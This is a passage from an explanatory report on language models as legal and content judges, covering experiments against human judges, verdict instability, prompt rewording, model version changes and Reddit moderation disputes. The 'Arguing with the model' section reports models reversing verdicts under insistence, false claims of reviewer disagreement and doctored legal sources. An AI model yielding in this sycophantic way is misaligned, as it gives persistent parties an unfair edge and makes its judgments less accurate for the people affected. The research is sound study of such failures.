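An earlier experiment by Spamann and Lars Klöhn did find that sympathy influenced judges. They gave 31 federal judges an appeal modeled on that of Momčilo Perišić, who headed the Yugoslav army's general staff. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding war crimes by supporting Bosnian Serb forces, and its appeals chamber overturned the conviction. The appeal depended on whether prosecutors had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support toward the crimes.

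About half of the judges received a precedent that required this proof, which favored reversing the conviction, and the rest received one that did not, which favored upholding it. Some read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students.

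In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran the case 100 times on GPT-4o, a 2024 model now several generations old. GPT-4o, the students and the judges differed most when the precedent favored conviction and the defendant was Horvat. GPT-4o upheld his conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 91 percent of the students and about 40 percent of the judges. Overall, the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold Vuković's conviction than Horvat's, and they showed no significant tendency to follow the precedent. GPT-4o and the students followed the precedent more often than not, and sympathy had no significant effect on their decisions.

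None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A defendant reading those opinions could not have told that remorse, or the lack of it, might have affected the outcome.

GPT-4o's individual verdicts were less stable than its averages. Posner and Saran later repeated all 100 runs with the same random seeds, which are meant to make a model's output reproducible. The effects of precedent and sympathy were much the same, but 24 of the 100 verdicts changed. A defendant gets only one verdict, so a stable average would not have protected someone whose verdict was among those 24.

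Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, its decisions still showed no effect of sympathy and no longer showed an effect of precedent. They then gave it Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when they told it to adopt each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time.

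Only the prompt that asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar produced a sympathy effect. Posner and Saran think this brought the model closer to the judges. But by their own description, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of what the judges did.

The later models varied more. Posner and Saran reran the case 14 times with different models and settings, and in 12 reruns the verdicts were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy at both settings tested. Llama 4 Scout showed a sympathy effect at both settings and GPT-4.1 at one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant at one setting. The result therefore does not show that language models ignore sympathy in general, only that particular models do at particular settings.

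Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o received summaries of the longest documents and so missed subtle cues that the newer models noticed. But by their own account of the design, the details about the defendant's character appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, both of which GPT-4o received in full.

### What counts as an error

The judges' 52 percent depends on what Klerman and Spamann counted as correct. Their answer is hard to dispute under the Wyoming rule but easier to dispute under the South Dakota standard. South Dakota courts follow the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, under which they consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties live and where their relationship is centered. According to a comment in the Restatement, a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship when the issue is damages. South Dakota's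 supreme court had applied the shared home state's law in two cases, and Klerman and Spamann argued that the standard had in effect become a rule.

Posner and Saran are not convinced, pointing out that the materials let a court depart from the law of the shared home state for several reasons, including its view of which state has the better law. On that reading, some of the 26 South Dakota judges who gave the "wrong" answer were using discretion the law allowed. One of them chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, and dismissed the argument from the shared home state as "trivial".

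The judges' written reasons only partly support this defense. The same judge suggested that Rodgers had lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, although the papers stated that he had lived there all his life. More importantly, 14 of the 26 judges wrote that the parties lived in different states. Rodgers had moved after the accident, but the doctrine depends on where people lived at the time. These judges misapplied the test, so discretion alone could explain at most 12 of the departures. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers.

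The comparison is cleaner for Wyoming because the rule there leaves little room for argument. GPT-5 gave the correct answer in all 100 runs, and the judges did so in 10 of 13 cases. Two of the three judges who departed from the rule cited a public policy exception to avoid the cap. The gap still favors GPT-5, but it is much smaller than in the overall figures and depends on very few judges.

The design also makes it hard to tell whether rules constrain judges more than standards do. Wyoming's rule points to the place of the accident and South Dakota's standard points to the shared home state, so the two differ in content as well as form. A judge who thinks the law of the place of the accident should apply would look obedient in Wyoming and disobedient in South Dakota. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary published by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann reported that judges with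 the South Dakota standard did tend to apply the law of the place of the accident. The comparison can also mislead for GPT-4.1, which scores as always following the standard and never following the rule, but more plausibly favors the law of the shared home state. To separate form from content, the experiment would also need a rule that points to the shared home state and a standard that points to the place of the accident.

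Another possibility is that some judges disliked the cap. Klerman and Spamann read the law as requiring the cap in 46 percent of cases, but the judges applied it in only 31 percent. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the Wyoming rule and 17 under the South Dakota standard, which would fit judges avoiding the cap more when the law gave them more discretion. Because there were only 61 judges, neither pair of researchers treats this explanation as established.

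A realist could defend these judges. The papers describe Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and the cap would cost her $500,000 that a court had already found she deserved. Fourteen state supreme courts, including Kansas's, have struck down similar caps. A judge who followed the letter of Kansas law in the experiment would have enforced a cap that the state's supreme court struck down a year or two later, in 2019, for violating the right to a jury trial.

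But the Kansas ruling gave public reasons and applied to every later plaintiff, whereas a judge who chooses Nebraska law to avoid the cap helps only one. Such a judge may also leave the real reason out of the opinion. In South Dakota, 17 judges chose Nebraska law when the correct answer was Kansas law, and none mentioned the cap. If any of them did have the cap in mind, Rodgers could not have challenged that reason on appeal, even though he would have had to pay about half of the $750,000 himself. GPT-4o, by contrast, mentioned that Nebraska has no cap in 7 of its 21 wrong answers.

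Posner also argues from the war crimes experiment that if professional judges are better than law students, and a model decides like a student, then the model is probably the worse judge. In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But students may be worse judges because they lack experience with witnesses, procedure and difficult lawyers, and still be right to follow precedent in this appeal. The students also reasoned differently from the model. In their written reasons, 63 percent of the students discussed policy, compared with 16 percent of the judges and none of GPT-4o's runs.

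Posner and Saran also discuss evidence that favors formalism. New York law tells judges to set bail based only on the risk that a defendant will not return to court, but many judges also consider the seriousness of the crime. A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm predicted this risk better than the judges did and could have reduced jailing by 41.9 percent without increasing crime. In that setting, departing from the law did measurable harm. Posner and Saran reply that few important laws have a single, measurable purpose, and they would limit AI decisions to low-stakes disputes in which rules apply mechanically, subject to human review.

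### From one correct answer to borderline cases

Klerman and Spamann needed cases with known correct answers to test whether judges follow the law, and true borderline cases don't have them. The Wyoming versions are not borderline, so GPT-5's perfect score on them shows that it can find the right rule in a long file and apply it despite irrelevant details. Several older models and some of the judges could not do this reliably.

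The South Dakota versions are closer to borderline, if Posner and Saran are right that the standard allows either answer. In that case, GPT-5's 100 out of 100 measures only how uniformly it settled an open question. When the accident happened in Nebraska and both parties lived in Kansas, 17 of the 23 judges who had the case awarded Parker $750,000, but every GPT-5 run would have limited her to $250,000. If GPT-5 decided the case, the parties could predict the result and settle early, but Parker's reading of the standard would have no chance of winning, even if it is as good as the other one. As with the Thai bar exam, asking a second model would not necessarily reveal the disagreement, because Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answers.

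*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real cases that call for more discretion. It collected 256 criminal cases from 18 countries and used 128 of them for testing. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual decision, a version that applied the statute without regard to circumstances, and a version that relied on unsupported legal grounds. The researchers then checked which of the three outcomes each model's outcome most resembled. GPT-5.6's outcome was closest to the court's in 94 percent of cases, compared with about 90 percent for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and 84 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

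When these four models missed, they chose the rigid outcome 39 times and the unsupported one 14 times. This suggests that newer commercial models still lean toward the letter of the law, although GPT-5.6 missed only eight times and Gemini's misses were split almost evenly between the two outcomes. The benchmark also treats one court's decision as correct, but the Second Circuit experiment suggests that another court might have decided some of these cases differently.

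In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models on 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. They kept the facts fixed, varied the quality of the arguments for each side, and measured how much the verdict depended on who was arguing. They did not score verdicts as correct or incorrect.

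## The same legal question asked many times

Appeals that divided the judges are a good test of repeat consistency because the losing side clearly had a credible argument. Suttle and Lillis altered the arguments in such appeals to see whether the verdict would change. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeated the same question without changes.

### Five hundred split appeals

The researchers started with 500 federal appeals court decisions in which two judges outvoted a third. They left out very short opinions, which tend to concern simple procedural points, very long ones, and lawsuits based on state law. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with instructions to change the names, present both sides with equal strength and give no hint of the result. They then asked three leading models of late 2024 each question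 20 times, at settings meant to make the output as repeatable as possible.

A model's stability on a question is the share of runs that gave its more frequent answer. If 14 of 20 runs favor one party, stability is 70 percent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model "unstable" on a question if even one of the 20 runs differs from the others.

| Model | Questions | Unstable on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
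| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 500 | 53 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 215 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 500 | 252 | 50.4% |
| o1 | 50 | 14 | 28.0% |

The companies have since replaced all four models in the table. The o1 figure is less certain than the others because the model was expensive to run and could not be run at the most repeatable setting.

A litigant would encounter inconsistency less often than these rates suggest, because a question counts as inconsistent if even one of its 20 answers differs. If a model favors the same party in 95 percent of runs, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 runs will favor the other party, but two people who each ask once will get the same verdict about 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini had disproportionately many questions on which only one or two runs differed.

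A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite verdicts on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In a case about commercial speech, for instance, a restriction had to be "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. The models upheld the restriction in some answers, finding that it met this test, and struck it down in others, finding that it did not. A losing party who received one of these opinions would have found little to criticize, and could not have known that the same model had also produced a sound opinion for the other side.

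Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. The comparison fits when a model's answers to the same question split 11 to 9, but not when they split 19 to 1.

### Why an identical prompt can produce a different answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, about three answers in ten will begin with "no". Lowering a setting called temperature shifts probability toward the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always picks that token.

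In The Volokh Conspiracy's *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, two critics of Judge Newsom's method report asking ChatGPT his trampoline question 100 times. Asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, it answered yes 68 times, no 18 times, and "could be" under certain conditions 14 times. Random drawing may explain why the answers varied. Two people who each asked once would get the same kind of answer only about half the time (0.68² + 0.18² + 0.14² = 0.51).

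Newsom noticed similar variation in a later case, about whether pointing a gun at someone leaves that person "physically restrained". He came to see it as useful, because ordinary speakers vary too and repeated answers might resemble a broad survey of them. The critics reply that 100 answers from one model are still one model's opinion. The effect of the temperature setting supports their view, because lowering it to 0 would make a split of 68 to 18 nearly unanimous without changing how anyone uses the word "landscaping".

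Blair-Stanek and Van Durme saw verdicts change even at temperature 0, which should in principle remove chance. They could not inspect the companies' systems, but one explanation they suggest is that the arithmetic varies. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

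A model performs a huge number of such additions for every token. Their order can depend on the type of chip and on how the server divides the work, which changes with the number of other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, one run may produce "however" where another produces "therefore". Each new token depends on those before it, so the two answers can then reach opposite conclusions. A long chain of reasoning contains more near ties than a one-word answer.

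The provider can also change the system without telling anyone. It may keep the same name on the screen while it updates the model, edits the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt, or sends some requests to a cheaper model. Asking for a dated version, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did, lowers this risk, but an outsider cannot confirm what actually ran.

An organization that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can remove all of these causes. It can set the temperature to 0, keep a copy of the model, and fix the order of the arithmetic, which slows the model somewhat. The same prompt will then always produce the same answer, but a reworded question is a different prompt and may still produce a different one.

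### Newer models and small changes to the prompt

For *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta asked nine models from late 2025 and early 2026 the same questions repeatedly. The models judged content rather than lawsuits, deciding whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, whether a statement was toxic, whether a machine had written a text, and whether an answer to a political question hedged or refused. For most of these tasks, the researchers deliberately chose borderline items.

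The researchers asked each question ten more times in identical form, then ten times with a different string of 64 random characters added to the instructions each time. Finally, they presented two opposing arguments in both orders. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed for five of the nine models, including the most and least stable.

| Model | Identical prompt | Random characters added | Arguments reordered |
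|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7 | 11.8 | 5.4 |

These figures are far below GPT-4o's 43 percent, but the two studies are hard to compare. One caption in *Jagged Judges* describes the first column as the share of items with any change in ten repeats, which resembles the measure for the split appeals. But a worked example in the paper counts the share of individual repeats that differ, which gives a lower number for the same behavior. The averages also include tasks graded on a five-point scale, where in most cases only a move of at least two points counted as a change. Rates were usually higher on yes-or-no tasks. For one set of safety questions, 9.0 percent of yes-or-no verdicts changed on repetition, compared with 4.3 percent of five-point verdicts.

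All nine models changed their verdicts at least slightly more often when the researchers added meaningless random characters. Real users change the text much more than that when they put a question in their own words.

Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, tested rewording on the largest scale. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had used case studies to argue that models could already help courts interpret contracts. Choi took five of their scenarios and generated 2,000 rewordings of each. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the answers varied considerably with the wording, regardless of which model Choi used or how he extracted the verdict.

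In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) re-examined examples published by supporters of the method and reached a similar view. Small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt altered the answers, often by enough to change who would win. They compare a single query to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. They also argue that making the answers consistent would not be enough, because a perfectly repeatable method can still measure something other than what the words mean to the people who use them.

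Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accept Choi's result and offer their own product, Arbitrus, as the remedy. Arbitrus is a classifier, a program that picks from a fixed set of outcomes. They report that it gave perfectly consistent answers on a smaller version of Choi's test, and they consider this the defining test of a judge. But a program that always answered "covered", whatever the facts or wording, would also pass it.

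Purushothama and colleagues also recorded how often each wording of the question in their insurance scenarios led a model to contradict its own majority verdict. Across the 2,070 combinations of a scenario and a model, this happened 188 times with the plain "yes or no" question, 275 times with "no or yes", and 1,256 times when the model was asked whether it disagreed that John was covered. Adding "not" to a statement that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was asked to agree with changed its share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points.

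GPT-4, the strongest model in that study, was more consistent than the overall figure suggests. It gave the same verdict for all nine wordings in only five of the 138 scenarios, but for at least seven wordings in 125. Purushothama and colleagues mostly chose models with little training beyond the initial training on large amounts of text, because Newsom's argument relies on the value of that initial training. The experiment is therefore a fair test of his argument, but a poor guide to how finished commercial products behave.

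They also compared the verdicts with those of ordinary people. With the plain question, GPT-4's leanings predicted the human majority in 83 percent of scenarios, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered". But to get that result, they had to use the human answers to set the cutoff between "covered" and "not covered". A judge with a new case would not have those answers, and would not know which wording of the question best matches the views of ordinary speakers.

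### Arguing with the model

ChatGPT's first answer to the critics writing in The Volokh Conspiracy was that installing the trampoline can be landscaping. They replied that they thought this was incorrect and asked again, without giving any new fact or argument. Its next answer was that such work typically is not landscaping.

*Jagged Judges* tested this systematically. After each verdict, the researchers replied with mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority or a false report that three independent reviewers all disagreed. The false report reversed the most verdicts when used as the first reply. Averaged across the four kinds of challenge, a single reply reversed 32 percent of GPT-5's verdicts and 26 percent of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's, but only 9 percent of Grok-4.1's and 7 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

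How consistently a model answered a repeated question did not predict how well it resisted argument. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent of the nine models when nobody challenged it, but under sustained pressure it changed 44 percent of its verdicts, the fourth-highest rate. A court that chose a model for its consistency could therefore end up with one that readily changes its verdict in favor of the more insistent party.

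The researchers also had a second model read the conversation and write fresh objections for up to ten turns. Averaged over the nine models, at least one of three such persuaders reversed 62 to 91 percent of verdicts, depending on the task. On one set of safety questions, the researchers compared the borderline items with a random sample. The scripted challenges were noticeably less effective on the random sample, but the persuaders reversed about 70 percent of verdicts in both groups.

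Appeals are pointless if a judge never changes a verdict, but a verdict should change only in favor of the better argument. Five of the six datasets had labels that the researchers treated as correct. Of the reversals under scripted pressure, 56 to 63 percent moved away from the label, as did 70 percent of those under the persuaders. The researchers concluded that pressure mostly makes verdicts worse.

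The figures show that letting people argue with these models made the verdicts less accurate overall. They don't show that a false argument persuades a model more easily than a true one, because even random reversals would mostly be mistakes. If a judge is right about 70 percent of yes-or-no questions and someone reverses a random selection of the verdicts, about 70 percent of the reversals will be wrong. The loss of accuracy could matter, to use the paper's example, in an automated appeal against a moderation decision, where the affected person, or a model acting for them, asks the first model to reconsider.

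*Jagged Judges* has no human comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have kept their verdicts. It does offer some evidence that the models changed theirs more often where people disagree. In one dataset, three people had labeled each item. When falsely told that three reviewers disagreed with them, the models reversed 37 percent of their yes-or-no verdicts on items where the labelers had split, and 27 percent where the labelers had been unanimous.

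In a courtroom, pressure is more likely to come as a citation. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether a later act repeals an earlier one or extends it. They supplied the relevant documents and then altered them, changing a date, the scope of an exception or the relative rank of two provisions. The instructions allowed the models to disregard material that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

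The models had trouble telling helpful legal sources from misleading ones and tended to rely on a false source over what they had learned in training. They handled medical questions better. Larger models made this error more often, which Molfetta and colleagues connect to those models' greater readiness to follow instructions. The test is severe, since a doctored copy of a regulation might well mislead a human judge too. But opposing counsel would normally look up the regulation and object, and a person arguing alone before a model may have nobody to do that.

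### When a new version takes over

Even a model that withstood all of this would eventually be replaced. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied three switches from a downloadable model to its successor, in the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They kept exact copies of each version, so hidden changes by a provider could not affect the results. The models scored machine-learning research proposals, which is more like grading than judging a dispute.

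Suppose a funder accepts the top 30 percent of proposals. Switching to the new version of the model changed 37 percent of that group for Qwen, 39 percent for Gemma and 59 percent for Mistral. If the two versions' scores had been unrelated, about 70 percent would have changed. Rescoring everything with the old version would also change some of the group, but each model's scores were very similar when repeated, so this probably accounts for a small part of the turnover.

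The newer models were not generally stricter. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma looked stricter on a small set of test proposals but not clearly so on the larger pool. The new Mistral gave the same score to 93 percent of the proposals. It still wrote specific commentary on each one, so an applicant who read only their own result would have seen nothing wrong.

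A model that gives nearly everyone the same score would do very well on a test of repeat consistency. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluates 21 models on about 541,000 judgments. It reports that counting exact matches, the usual way to validate models as judges, overstates how well they tell good answers from bad ones.

The right response depends on what has changed. If every score moves by the same amount, the user can adjust the pass mark. If the new version ranks the proposals differently, no adjustment will restore the old order, and someone has to score them again. If the new version gives every proposal the same score, it should not be used for that task. Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 test calls on examples from the same field to find out which of these has happened, before using the new model for any decisions. Mistral's new version still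 distinguished good code from bad, so a check on code would not have revealed its failure in another field.

### Majority votes and stored answers

The usual remedy for random variation is to ask several times and take the majority answer. Suppose a model favors the landlord in 80 percent of runs on a particular tenancy dispute. Two single runs will reach the same verdict 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If two tribunals each run the model five times and adopt the majority verdict, each will find for the landlord about 94 percent of the time, and the two will agree 89 percent of the time (0.942² + 0.058²).

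Voting helps least in the closest cases, where it would be most useful.

| Share of runs favoring the landlord | Two single runs agree | Two majorities of 5 agree | Two majorities of 101 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 68% | 89% | over 99% |
| 60% | 52% | 57% | 96% |
| 55% | 51% | 52% | 74% |

The table assumes that the runs are independent and that the model's leaning stays the same. Voting makes the verdict follow that leaning more reliably, whether or not the leaning is right. If the tenant should win the dispute in the second row, a single run gets it right 20 percent of the time and a majority of five only 6 percent. Voting removes only errors that differ from run to run, so a misreading of the lease that appears in most runs will win the vote.

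Polling different models helps only if they make different mistakes. On the split appeals, pairs of models agreed with each other 70 to 79 percent of the time, but each model agreed with the actual court only 46 percent (Gemini) to 54 percent (GPT-4o) of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that o1's summaries may have favored one side on some questions, or that similar training produces similar answers. In either case, a panel of the three models would have had the same bias. The court's verdict may also be wrong, since a third of the judges on each panel rejected it.

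A provider could also store the first answer and return it to everyone who asks the same question. Repeated questions would then get perfectly consistent answers, with almost no extra computation. But if the model would give one answer 55% of the time and the other 45%, the stored answer is chosen almost at random, and everyone who asks later receives it. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) points out that settings that make a model always return the same output do not make it reliable, because a single answer can misrepresent the range of answers the model would give.

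*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) shows that a verdict alone can hide how inconsistently a model reaches it. GPT-4o-mini repeatedly compared two responses to the same request and chose the better one. The majority verdict was "A" on both one coding question and one knowledge question, but the flip rate was 46 percent on the first and 0 percent on the second. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns that in a legal dispute, a single answer can push aside the competing readings that the parties are arguing about.

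Newsom's suggestion of reporting percentages avoids this problem. A tenant who learns that the model split 11 to 9 has a good reason to ask for a human decision. If the split was 20 to 0, the tenant needs a different argument. The split measures how consistently the model answers, not how likely it is to be right. Disagreement among models is a better warning sign than one model's disagreement with itself. In *Jagged Judges*, the correlation with how easily an item's verdicts changed under pressure had an average strength of 0.59 for the size of the majority among the nine models, compared with 0.42 for repeat consistency.

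### Why GPT-5 did so well on the car accident

Posner and Saran found GPT-5 correct in all 200 runs of the choice-of-law problem, which seems hard to reconcile with models reversing themselves on 10 to 50 percent of legal questions in another experiment. The two experiments differ in how open the questions were and how old the models were, and there is some evidence that both differences matter.

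Klerman and Spamann designed the car accident to have a correct answer under each state's law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases on which the judges had disagreed and had the arguments rewritten to be equally strong. A small numerical difference or an unlucky draw is much more likely to change the verdict on the second kind of question, because the two answers start out closer together.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) describes an experiment that gave the same four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, different kinds of legal questions and ran each task 1,000 times. The models were consistent 97 to 100 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge. When they had to apply legal principles to new facts, they were consistent 62 to 92 percent of the time on simpler problems and 17 to 61 percent on complicated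 ones. Two answers counted as consistent only if both the outcome and the reasoning matched, so many of the mismatched answers may have reached the same outcome through different reasoning. Long answers can also differ in more ways than multiple-choice answers. Even so, the drop is large and fits the explanation that open questions produce more variation.

The age of the model matters too. GPT-4o made mistakes on the car accident case that GPT-5 did not. GPT-4o was also unstable on 43 percent of the split appeals, but that result is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would handle them.

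GPT-5 was less consistent in *Jagged Judges*, where it changed 4.6 percent of its verdicts on borderline content when the prompt was identical. It was also one of the models most likely to change its verdict after a single challenge. The researchers ran it with its reasoning mode switched off, which may have made it less consistent. Posner and Saran did not have anyone argue with its choice-of-law answers, so its perfect score does not show how it would respond to a persistent litigant.

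Running the 500 split appeals on current models would show how much of the improvement extends to questions that divide judges. A model that answered each appeal the same way in all 20 runs would be more predictable than GPT-4o. But each appeal has a published dissent, and the model would always reject one of two arguable readings, as GPT-5 did under South Dakota's standard.

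## Reddit: where human moderators overrule one another

When appeal judges disagree, the outvoted judge can publish a dissent, which is how Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found 500 divided cases. Moderators of online forums disagree too, but outsiders can seldom tell. Reddit is a partial exception because some of its communities, called subreddits, publish a log of what their moderators do. Each subreddit has its own rules and volunteer moderators.

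*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) uses five years of these logs from 24 communities. It covers the 4,272,178 actions that approved or removed a post or comment. The 783 human moderators took 56 percent of these actions, and 67 bots took the rest. One common bot, AutoModerator, applies filters that the moderators write, such as one that removes any comment containing a listed word. The data stop at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 so that moderators' use of chatbots could not affect the results.

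### One comment, three decisions

In the paper's opening example, AutoModerator removes a comment because of a word filter. A human moderator restores it. A second human moderator removes it again, and it stays removed.

The study treats a comment and all the moderation actions on it as one case. A case is disputed if at least two moderators, including bots, took opposite actions. The example therefore became a dispute when the first person restored the comment, and a dispute between humans when the second person removed it. A moderator who reverses only their own decision does not create a dispute, so the study measures disagreement between moderators, not whether the same moderator decides consistently.

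Alipour and colleagues report that one in seven moderation cases is disputed, but this is the share of actions, not comments. Disputes account for 578,251 actions, or 13.5 percent of the total. Each dispute involves at least two actions, so at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the log were disputed, or about one in 13.

The figures on bots are harder to reconcile. Counted by action, 54 percent of the disputed activity came from disputes among humans only and 46 percent from disputes that included a bot. Counted by sequence, 87 percent of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human, and only 8 percent began and ended with a human. For both to be true, the disputes among humans would have to be extraordinarily long, averaging at least 28 actions per comment. The disputes with a bot contain 266,786 actions, and each dispute takes at least two, so there are at most 133,393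 of them. If these make up at least 92 percent of all disputes, at most about 11,300 disputes remain for humans alone, and these must account for 311,465 actions.

Moderators are unlikely to have disputed thousands of comments at such length, so at least one of the published shares is probably wrong or uses a different unit from the one stated. Outsiders can't check because the researchers withheld the data for ethical reasons. Bots were involved in just under half of the disputed activity by one count and more than 90% of the disputes by the other.

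### What moderators disagree about

When a bot took the first action in a dispute, it removed the comment 95 percent of the time. When a human acted first, they approved the comment 69 percent of the time. In 93 percent of the sequences that went from a bot to a human, the bot removed the comment and the next action was a human approving it.

Many of these reversals corrected mistakes made by crude filters. AutoModerator removed a comment about body fat because it contained "europoor", a word on a list meant to catch racism. Another filter, written to enforce a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment about education because "entrenched" contains the letters "tren".

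Alipour and colleagues conclude that bots remove too much. The percentages don't show how often, because they cover only disputes, and a removal counts as a dispute only if someone reverses it. Bots took about 1.88 million actions. Even if all 289,000 possible disputes began with a bot, people reversed at most about 15 percent of the bots' actions. The rest may have been correct, or nobody may have looked at them. In some political communities, AutoModerator removed comments for containing words like "idiot", including one from a user who was scrolling "like an idiot", and the moderators there rarely intervened. The same kind of mistake is counted as a dispute only in communities where moderators reverse it.

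To find out which subjects cause disputes, the researchers used the reasons that moderators and bots entered in the log. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had an interpretable reason, so a user usually couldn't have learned from the log why a comment had disappeared. The researchers excluded the almost 40 percent of comments that were logged because moderators were reviewing a whole thread.

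Among the rest, trolling accounted for almost 10 percent of disputed cases and 5 percent of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment, posting private information and brigading, in which members of one community descend on another to sway its discussions, were also over-represented among disputed cases. Formatting problems made up about 11 percent of undisputed cases and a smaller share of disputed ones. This is roughly what we would expect from the difference between rules and standards, because a program can check a rule such as a minimum comment length, while a moderator must judge what someone intended before calling them a troll.

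### Seniority

Alipour and colleagues studied 11,587 pairs of actions in which one moderator reversed another, comparing how long each had been a moderator. The one who made the reversal had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 65 days. The researchers describe this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues.

The average supports only a weak version of that claim. If the pairs were independent, an interval of that width implies that the difference in seniority had a standard deviation of about 770 days, far larger than the average of 51 days. If the differences were roughly normally distributed, the junior moderator would have overruled the senior one in almost half of the pairs. The researchers also had joining dates for only 465 of the 783 human moderators.

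Senior moderators have more power as well as more experience. A moderator near the top of a subreddit's moderator list can remove those below, so a newcomer may leave a senior colleague's decision in place without agreeing with it.

### Six models and the moderators' final decisions

The researchers then tested whether language models could predict how these cases ended. They sampled 1,000 cases from each community. Half were disputed, and equal numbers ended in approval and removal. Each model received the subreddit's name, description and rules, along with the comment, and had to approve or remove it.

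The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for removals and the F1 for approvals, so a model can't score well by getting only the more common verdict right. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. For removals, precision is the share of the model's removals that the moderators also removed in the end, and recall is the share of the moderators' final removals that the model also removed. If the outcomes divide evenly, flipping a coin scores about 0.50 and always answering "remove" scores 0.33.

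| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Llama 70B was the best model overall, although Qwen 32B scored slightly higher on cases where human moderators disagreed. Neither did much better than chance on those cases. Scores were also poor on undisputed cases, where Llama 70B barely beat Llama 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. The larger model probably gained so little because the prompt lacked information the moderators had.

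Alipour and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that disputes among humans are inherently harder and that better models may not help. Their evidence comes from a smaller language model, RoBERTa, which they trained to predict the final action from the comment's text. For each comment, they measured how much reading the text raised the probability of the actual outcome:

score = log₂(probability after reading) − log₂(probability without reading)

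If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is 0.68. If it falls to 0.2, the score is −1.32, which means the text was misleading. Disputes among humans generally scored lower than undisputed human decisions. One disputed comment, "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment", scored −2.89 because the moderators had removed it.

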